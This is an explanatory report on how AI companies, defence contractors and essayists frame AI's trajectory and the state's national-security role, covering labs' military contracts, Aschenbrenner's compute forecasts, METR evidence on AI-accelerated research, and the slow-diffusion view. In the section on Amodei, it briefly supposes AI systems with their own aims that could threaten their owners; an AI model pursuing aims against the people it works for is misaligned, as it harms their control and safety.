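# How AI Companies, Defence Contractors and Essayists Describe AI's Future and the State's Role in National Security

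## Who is making the case, and the questions each account answers

Private companies lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence, which is unusual for a technology with large military uses. With nuclear energy, by contrast, European academics supplied the first ideas, the US government built the bomb, and companies began to run power stations only after a 1954 law allowed them to, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments therefore learn much of what they know about AI from the people who sell it. Company heads, defence contractors and widely read essayists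 have given them conflicting accounts of where the technology is going and what the state should do.

Communication scholars would call each of these accounts a framing. Robert Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that people frame a subject when they pick out certain parts of it and make those parts more noticeable, which favours one view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame and how to solve it. In his example, American reporters during the Cold War presented foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended US support for the other side.

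Framing can change a decision even when every statement is true. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described the safe option as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 percent did when they described the same option as letting 400 die. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience, and this applies to texts about AI as well.

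Accounts of AI differ on four questions: how fast and how far it will develop, what the main danger is, who should control it, and what the state should do. Time will at least partly settle the first question. Answers to the other three also depend on which losses a speaker thinks are worst and which institutions they trust.

The answers to these questions depend on one another less than the writers tend to suggest. Segal reports that many lab leaders think superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, and someone who believes that has grounds for emergency measures that someone expecting decades of slow change does not. But the forecast doesn't determine which measures to take. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both expect far more capable AI, but Axios' *AI's manifesto war* contrasts Amodei's fear that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can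 contain them with Zuckerberg's fear that a handful of gatekeepers will hold them.

### The vocabulary of the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary soon after. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Amodei prefers the phrase "powerful AI" for something close to it. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. These terms all describe what a system can do, and CNAS points out that a system could reach AGI and still change little if companies and governments were slow to adopt it.

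On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the federal government, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The new name covers whatever US law already defined as AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), so it does not imply superhuman ability. The change illustrates Entman's point, taken from the sociologist William Gamson, that once people accept a term, anyone who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood.

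Compute is the advanced chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. That gap explains much of the US government's interest in export controls, which are legal limits on selling a technology to foreigners or giving them access to it. The technology here may be chips, the tools for making them, or the models themselves.

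A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. When a company publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. The company cannot recall it, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights and customers send their requests to its servers. A closed model can still be partly copied through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the closed model's answers to gain some of its abilities at a lower cost.

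The last term, securitisation, comes from the study of international relations. It means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional state measures become acceptable. Securitisation is one kind of framing, and a speech can be an example of it whether or not the threat is real.

### The speakers and what they stand to gain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, led by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, keep their most capable models closed and sell access to them. Forecasts of rapid progress help such companies raise money for compute. In July 2026, for example, Hassabis wrote of a change greater than the Industrial Revolution, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). The labs may also gain from strict rules, since limits on distillation or open weights would mainly affect rivals who copy models or give them away. That same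 month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the three men as converging on one diagnosis and similar remedies. Either shared interests or shared knowledge could explain that agreement.

Meta and Nvidia benefit when AI models are freely available. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it can afford to give away what its competitors sell. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Meta has also struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a company that is behind loses less by publishing its work. Nvidia, under Jensen Huang, sells the chips, so every business that runs its own model is a possible customer. Export controls close off markets for those chips.

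Palantir makes data-analysis software, and Fortune (2024) called it "steeped in military contracts". Anduril builds drones and other autonomous military systems. Both gain if defence ministries spend more on software and buy from newer suppliers. Both also partner with the labs, so these groups are not fully separate.

The essayists and scholars have less to sell, but they still have interests at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024) and then started an investment fund based on its forecast. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).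 All of these writers have reputations tied to their forecasts, and think tanks depend on donors.

If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Huang would profit from open models whether or not they help defenders against hackers, so his profit isn't evidence either way. Dismissing testimony from interested parties would also exclude the best-informed testimony because, as Segal observes, people inside the labs have most of the insight into new models' strengths and weaknesses.

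A speaker's interest in a claim matters more when others can't check it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws, and it held the model back from public release. The announcement also served as advertising, but the people who maintain the software can check whether the flaws exist. Nobody can yet check a forecast about the balance of power in 2035, so the speaker's stake should count for more there. Claims that go against the speaker's interests deserve extra credit, though less when the rule being proposed would hurt a competitor more.

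### How the labs came to work for the armed forces

The labs were not always military suppliers. In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. Google "should not be in the business of war", the signers wrote in April 2018, as quoted in Trushaa Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that Google would let the contract run until it ended in March 2019 and not renew it. Palantir later took up Maven work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also published a list of AI uses that the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, it included weapons whose main purpose is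 to injure people, and surveillance that breaks international norms.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed that the company had removed the second phrase without announcing it, while still prohibiting the use of its service to develop or use weapons. A spokesman said that OpenAI wanted room for national security work such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argued that a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control, so a company that helps run the system cannot claim to stay out of weapons.

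Others followed within the year. On 4 November 2024 Meta made an exception to its ban on military use of its Llama models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). The company's announcement, Nick Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), listed partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. At about the same time Anthropic arranged to offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies, a change that *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* discussed alongside Meta's. OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on what the two companies called "national security missions", according to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025).

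Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, saying in *Responsible AI* that a global competition for AI leadership was under way and that democracies should lead it. The company replaced its list of forbidden uses with a promise to respect widely accepted principles of international law and to weigh benefits against risks case by case. Google's executives now pointed to a contest between states, whereas the protesters of 2018 saw the danger in Google's own work.

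The Pentagon then awarded a contract to OpenAI on 16 June 2025, and on 14 July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. CDAO's release (2025) gives a ceiling of $200 million for each of the four. The total reaches $800 million only if the Pentagon takes up every option, as Breaking Defense noted in *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). According to the contract notice reproduced by HigherGov, the government initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1 percent of the ceiling.

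These were small sums for the companies. Breaking Defense calculated in *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) that even the full $200 million would have equalled 2 percent of the $10 billion in yearly revenue that OpenAI claimed. Immediate income therefore explains little of the labs' turn to defence work. The contract did give OpenAI a way into that work, and the company told DefenseScoop in *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* that the project could lead to a follow-on production agreement. OpenAI also said that its policies still forbade developing or using weapons, while a Pentagon official said in the same article that the department needed such partners to "increase Joint Force lethality". Suchman's objection fits these two statements rather well.

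By May 2026 the remaining limits were in dispute. Beatrice Nolan reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted military use of their models for any lawful purpose, and that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing. Staff had less power to object than in 2018. A former Google employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise.

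### The speakers against the four questions

The heads of the labs, Meta and Nvidia set out their answers at length in a burst of essays and letters between June and August 2026. Altman is the hardest to place, since he backs investment in open models, sells closed ones and wants the government to have an emergency brake. Reduced to a line each, the main positions are these:

| Speaker | How fast and how far | Main danger | Who should control AI | What the state should do |
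|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | Superintelligence within years | Development outruns human control | Governments, through democratic processes | Build tools to slow development if needed |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | "Powerful AI" within a few years | Dangerous abilities spread, including to China | Developers who must pass safety tests | Require testing; tighten limits on chips and distillation |
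| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Greater change than the Industrial Revolution | A race that leaves too little time for care | Labs under an industry-funded standards body | Oversee the body; later make its tests binding |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Superintelligence is coming | A few companies and governments hold it all | Individuals, each with their own AI | Support open models; help with safety testing |
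| Nvidia (Huang) | Rapid spread through every industry | Concentrated control weakens America | Many developers | Back open models; let American chips sell abroad |
| Palantir, Anduril | AI already matters in war | Rival states arm themselves first | Elected governments, with companies as suppliers | Buy faster, and from newer firms |
| Aschenbrenner | AGI around 2027, superintelligence soon after | China steals the technology or catches up | A US government project | Take charge of development and secure the labs |
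| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Superintelligence may come soon | One state's bid for sole control, or loss of human control | No single state | Deter such bids by threatening sabotage |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades of gradual adoption | Misuse, accidents and concentrated power | Many hands, under ordinary institutions | Build resilience and help adoption along |

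## The forecast that AI will soon decide which states are powerful

Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei and the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* write in very different styles, but they give governments much the same argument:

1. The abilities of AI models will keep rising at roughly the pace of recent years.
2. Within a few years, AI will do most or all of the work of AI research.
3. Once it does, progress will speed up sharply.
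4. The state that leads in AI will then hold a military and economic lead that its rivals cannot resist.
5. AI is therefore a matter of national security before it is anything else.

Someone can accept that AI will automate research and still doubt that this would put one state in command of the others. Most of the evidence that appeared in 2026 is about the automation of research.

### Aschenbrenner's arithmetic

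The best-known version of the forecast is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which relies on "counting the OOMs", or orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a threefold increase is about half of one. Aschenbrenner counts them in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training method. A new algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power adds one OOM, as does training with ten times as much computing power.

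He estimates that training compute for frontier models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half, mostly because companies spent more. Algorithmic efficiency had improved at about the same rate, judging by image-recognition research from 2012 to 2021 and a less certain estimate for language models. Together the two trends multiply effective compute by ten each year. His figures for OpenAI's GPT models, in orders of magnitude, are as follows:

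| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Sum | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 |

From this he expects another increase of about 100,000-fold, or five orders of magnitude, in the four years after GPT-4. His own yearly rates give only four orders of magnitude over four years, or 10,000-fold. To get five, he needs either the larger computing cluster, which he estimates would cost over $100 billion, or a fifth year of growth, counted from 2022, when OpenAI says it finished GPT-4's main training. The missing factor of ten doesn't refute the forecast, but it makes "another jump of the same size" a looser estimate than the graphs suggest.

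Aschenbrenner then adds "unhobbling", his word for fixes that let a model use abilities it already has. Examples are training it on human feedback, having it write out its reasoning before it answers, and giving it software tools. He expects these gains to turn chatbots into agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and then into something close to a remote employee, but he doesn't give a yearly rate for them.

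The last step in the argument is from effective compute to intelligence. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that another jump of the same size would reach expert level. He admits that such comparisons are flawed. Nobody has measured how many years of schooling an order of magnitude of effective compute corresponds to. His target also shifts between a model that can do an AI researcher's work, one as smart as people with doctorates, and one that can replace a remote worker, though a model could meet one of these standards without meeting another.

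Aschenbrenner thought a shortage of training text could threaten the trend. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), and a crawl of the web held perhaps 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. He bet that developers would get round the shortage with artificial data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes. These methods have worked so far, at least in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

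Aschenbrenner argues that, after AGI, hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress (at least five orders of magnitude) into a year or less. He says the resulting superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage", and he expects this to push the US government into running its own project.

### Amodei's country of geniuses and the *AI 2027* scenario

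Amodei reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) imagines that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his image for powerful AI, appears in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and they work hundreds of times faster than people do. He asks the reader to assess the situation as the national security adviser of a major state. Amodei answers that a competent official might call it "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

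Amodei is more careful about the forecast than his image of a country of geniuses suggests. He writes that continued exponential growth "is not certain", though he thinks a decade-long record supports it. He also says that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from obedient to alien. Their motives matter to a government because an obedient country of geniuses would strengthen its owner, while one with its own aims might threaten its owner first.

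The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presented the argument as a scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario has two endings, one in which the developers race and one in which they slow down. The group drew on trends, war games and expert comments, and said it aimed to predict accurately. Many readers took the title as a firm date, so the group later added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its median estimates were later.

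Those estimates have changed a lot. One milestone is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define it as AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecaster had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before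 2029.

### Progress on tasks with checkable answers

The evidence for continued progress is good. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and works out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. METR's original plot showed the best models' time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The average doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was longer, at a little over six months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

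Even people who study the trend closely have had trouble predicting it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, so she thought her guess was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The measurement is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the March figure.

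Statisticians have looked for flaws in the trend itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger called ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. He found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the longer tasks, which might also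 change the doubling time.

AI's horizon on software tasks (the length of task it can complete) is not enough to predict when it could replace a research staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, counted this among the "huge weaknesses" of their earlier method, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

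### How much AI research AI can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September 2026 that the company had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Success rates the company published two months later show that in October its agents completed without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. These are the company's estimates for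 its own staff's work, so they are more realistic than a benchmark but harder for outsiders to check.

AI models have done less well on work that is hard to check. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree on how to interpret the gap. The employees' tasks are both more difficult and harder to verify, so the gap alone does not show which of these differences causes the weaker performance.

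METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models are improving here too. METR rates the newest as "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, and rated those of a year earlier as clearly below it. This result fits both the sceptics' view that judgement is a separate obstacle and the believers' view that judgement is improving a year or two behind coding.

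The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. On an index that combines many tests, most of them with checkable answers, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup.

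Both numbers are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, and the 80 percent is explicitly a guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic said the details could help other developers catch up. That reason is believable, but without the evidence, governments have to rely on METR's word for a claim that could shape their policy, about a company that had just sold shares to the public.

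A small METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), provides similar evidence. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 while they worked for up to eight hours on making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that the others reached in eight. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, which suits AI well because a script's speed is easy to measure. But random assignment makes the difference easier to attribute to the model than in the company data, where many things changed at once.

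### Whether progress would then explode

The November update to *AI 2027* relies heavily on METR's assessment. If AI accounts for four fifths of an increase in speed from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of their scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, this result had a less than 4 percent chance.

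The group then made projections using several methods. A simple extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, pointed to the second half of 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's figure, pointed to February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use data from the same company. If METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high, the dates will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

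Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, separates two claims that such forecasts tend to merge: that AI will soon automate AI research, and that an intelligence explosion will follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The loop speeds up by itself only if all three links are strong enough.

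He now thinks that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. His doubts are about the second, because researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a thousand times more AI labour may achieve little if everyone is waiting for the same computers. He thinks that a doubling of speed without hitting that limit rules out the most pessimistic views, but the limit could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so finding them would take more compute as well as more ideas. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic removed that part of the analysis too, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

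Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, makes the opposite case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The disagreement is over whether a feedback loop that has so far roughly doubled the pace of progress can increase it tenfold, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to settle that.

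### How Aschenbrenner's dates have fared

Aschenbrenner's near-term predictions have mostly been accurate. He expected models to match experts within a generation or two on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. The best model at the time scored about 60 percent, and specialists scored about 80. OpenAI's o3 surpassed the specialists in December 2024. He also expected chatbots to become agents, and they have. His prediction that machines would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 has held for exams and most programming exercises, but not for whole jobs.

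His main prediction, that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, is not due for another year. The engineering half looks likely, but the research half is less certain, and OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, falls slightly after his date. His least accurate belief so far is that the models' remaining weaknesses were mostly obvious handicaps that developers could remove quickly. Developers have spent more than two years removing them, and the resulting agents are very capable, but their success still varies widely from one kind of task to another. His predictions of superintelligence by the end of the decade and a government project by 2027 or 2028 are not yet due.

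### From a lead in AI to power over other states

A good record of forecasting AI's abilities does not make the claim about military power reliable, because there is far less evidence for that claim. The value of a lead depends on how fast the leader is progressing. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month lead equals about a year of progress at the earlier rate. If AI compressed a decade of algorithmic progress into one year, the same lead would equal five years of progress, and the rival's methods would be about 300 times less efficient. Anyone who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion therefore also has reason to doubt that a lead would give a decisive advantage.

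Nuclear weapons are the first obstacle. A state that can still destroy several of its enemy's cities after losing every battle can refuse most demands, however poor its software is. North Korea is far behind the United States in nearly every technology, but its nuclear weapons still make attacking it extremely dangerous. Those who expect a decisive advantage answer that nuclear forces survive by staying hidden, and that an AI years ahead in science might locate submarines and mobile launchers, disable the systems that command them, or make missile defence reliable. Nothing rules this out, but the attacker would need it to work almost perfectly the first time, without rehearsing against the real forces. The rival could also disperse its weapons or put them on higher alert as soon as it suspected an attack.

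Weapons also take time to build. A datacentre can produce a design for a new submarine or interceptor, but the leading state must then obtain materials, build factories, run tests and train crews, which usually takes years. If its lead in AI lasts only months, the rival may have the same design before either side has the weapon. Proponents reply that cyberattacks need no factory, that software updates can improve drones and missiles already in service, and that AI-directed robots could build factories much faster than people do. The cyberattack point is the most convincing, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos already find many serious software flaws, but defenders can use the same models to find and repair those flaws. Building factories with robots would require heavy industry to accelerate as well, and measurements of coding and research offer no evidence that it will.

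The rival can also copy the leader's technology. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, but this did not make the Soviet Union give up Eastern Europe. Soviet spies obtained the American design, and the first Soviet bomb followed it closely. A trained model is easier to steal than a bomb because it is a file. Among the forecast's proponents, Aschenbrenner complains that the labs are handing China the key secrets for AGI "on a silver platter", and Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model too.

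They answer that theft can be made harder, and that a stolen model soon falls behind when progress is fast. A thief also needs chips to run it, and China has far fewer of them than the United States. This is a fair reply for an ordinary model, but whoever steals a model that can do AI research can start the same feedback loop, slowed only by having fewer chips. A lasting lead would then depend more on security and the supply of chips than on who built such a model first.

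A model that can break into power stations is a security matter even for a state that doesn't expect AI to bring a decisive advantage. Putting security before everything else takes a stronger argument, and Amodei's thought experiment reaches that conclusion partly because he chose a security official for it. A finance minister who learned of 50 million tireless experts would probably ask first about wages and jobs. Amodei worries about jobs too. Axios reported that he expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

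## The forecast that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations need that long to change how they work. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply a small effect. Tests of coding and research measure what AI models can do, but a country gains little from an ability that hardly anyone there uses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformation to take decades even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They disagree with Aschenbrenner and Amodei mostly about what happens after a lab has built a very capable model.

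### Methods, applications and adoption

People often use "AI progress" to mean several things at once. Methods are techniques and the models that result from them, such as large language models. Applications are the products that companies build on those models. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the World Bank, use software as an example. The language model is the method and an AI code editor is the application. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, after much more adaptation, software becomes extremely personalised.

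Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to progress slowly wherever mistakes do serious harm and nobody can simulate the work. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because crashes are dangerous and developers could expand road tests only gradually. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it one sector, or even one firm, at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks because a test can leave out much of what a job requires. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law much more than the skills of a working lawyer.

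"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electric factory as its main example of slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently and giving workers more autonomy. They learned how to do this only through experiments in many industries.

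AI seems to be spreading faster than that. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology. Their reply has weakened since 2025. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. But firms can use AI daily without changing how they are organised.

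### Ding's history of general-purpose technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies a similar argument to the rise and fall of great powers. He argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it or dominating a new industry. A general-purpose technology is one with uses across most of the economy, such as steam power, electricity or computing. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy with the help of machine tools, interchangeable parts and a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American firms used computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States.

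Ding draws on few cases, and the United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials. His history is better at showing that a lead in invention isn't enough than at showing how much of a country's growth comes from diffusion.

Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), which uses electricity as its main case. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects military strength broadly and after a long delay, and that much of the effect comes indirectly through industry. Most of electricity's military value came after its early uses, such as the telegraph and the searchlight. In 1905 a Japanese cruiser used radio to report the approach of the Russian fleet before the battle of Tsushima. Working radar came only in the 1930s, half a century after Edison's power station.

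The indirect effects were at least as large. American aircraft makers in the Second World War needed vast amounts of aluminium, which takes a lot of electricity to smelt. Federal dams on the Columbia and Tennessee rivers supplied much of it. A rival that stole every American radar design would still have lacked the dams, the smelters and the people who knew how to run them. If AI follows the same course, a stolen model will be worth less to a state whose firms and armed forces can't make good use of it.

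Ding argues in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) that China, like the Soviet Union in the 1960s, has a "diffusion deficit", meaning its ability to spread new technology lags well behind its ability to invent it. Patents, scientific papers and research spending measure only invention, so they make a country with this deficit look stronger than it is.

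Cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power and software over the internet, is a useful comparison for AI because both depend on businesses changing how they work. ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China’s Cloud* cites a 2014 McKinsey report that found Chinese firms spent 2 percent of revenue on information technology, half the global average. Many lacked the orderly data and standard procedures that make cloud services worthwhile, and because labour was cheap, it was often easier to hire people than to buy software. As a result, many use the cloud only for basic tasks such as running a website. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding expects AI to face similar obstacles, along with regulation and a shortage of skilled workers.

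However, the spending figure is old, and China has sometimes skipped a stage, as when its consumers went from cash to phone payments without widely using credit cards. Freely available models might let its firms skip a stage again. In Sinica's interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, Ding discusses whether China's tech companies and its enthusiasm for open-source software are closing the gap. Current data on how deeply Chinese firms use AI would be better evidence than data on how they used computers in 2014.

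Critics also question whether earlier technologies are a good guide. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. One difference especially relevant to the speed of adoption is that an AI agent can already help rewrite a firm's software and instructions, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. But the agent still cannot change the law on who is liable for its mistakes, or make managers trust its work.

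### What the forecast asks of governments

If AI is adopted slowly but the knowledge of how to build it spreads anyway, a state gains little by trying to keep the technology secret. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, which they define, following earlier scholars, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". This means acting before an attack or accident to limit the damage, for example through warning systems, requirements to report accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for developers who use AI to find security flaws in their own software. Governments would also need more technical staff and more research on how criminals use AI. These measures would be useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

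Governments would also help people adopt AI. Regulation can speed up adoption as well as slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the US ESIGN Act of 2000, a law on electronic signatures that helped online commerce grow. Ding's history suggests that governments should also train many ordinary engineers, because a few brilliant laboratories cannot change how a whole economy works.

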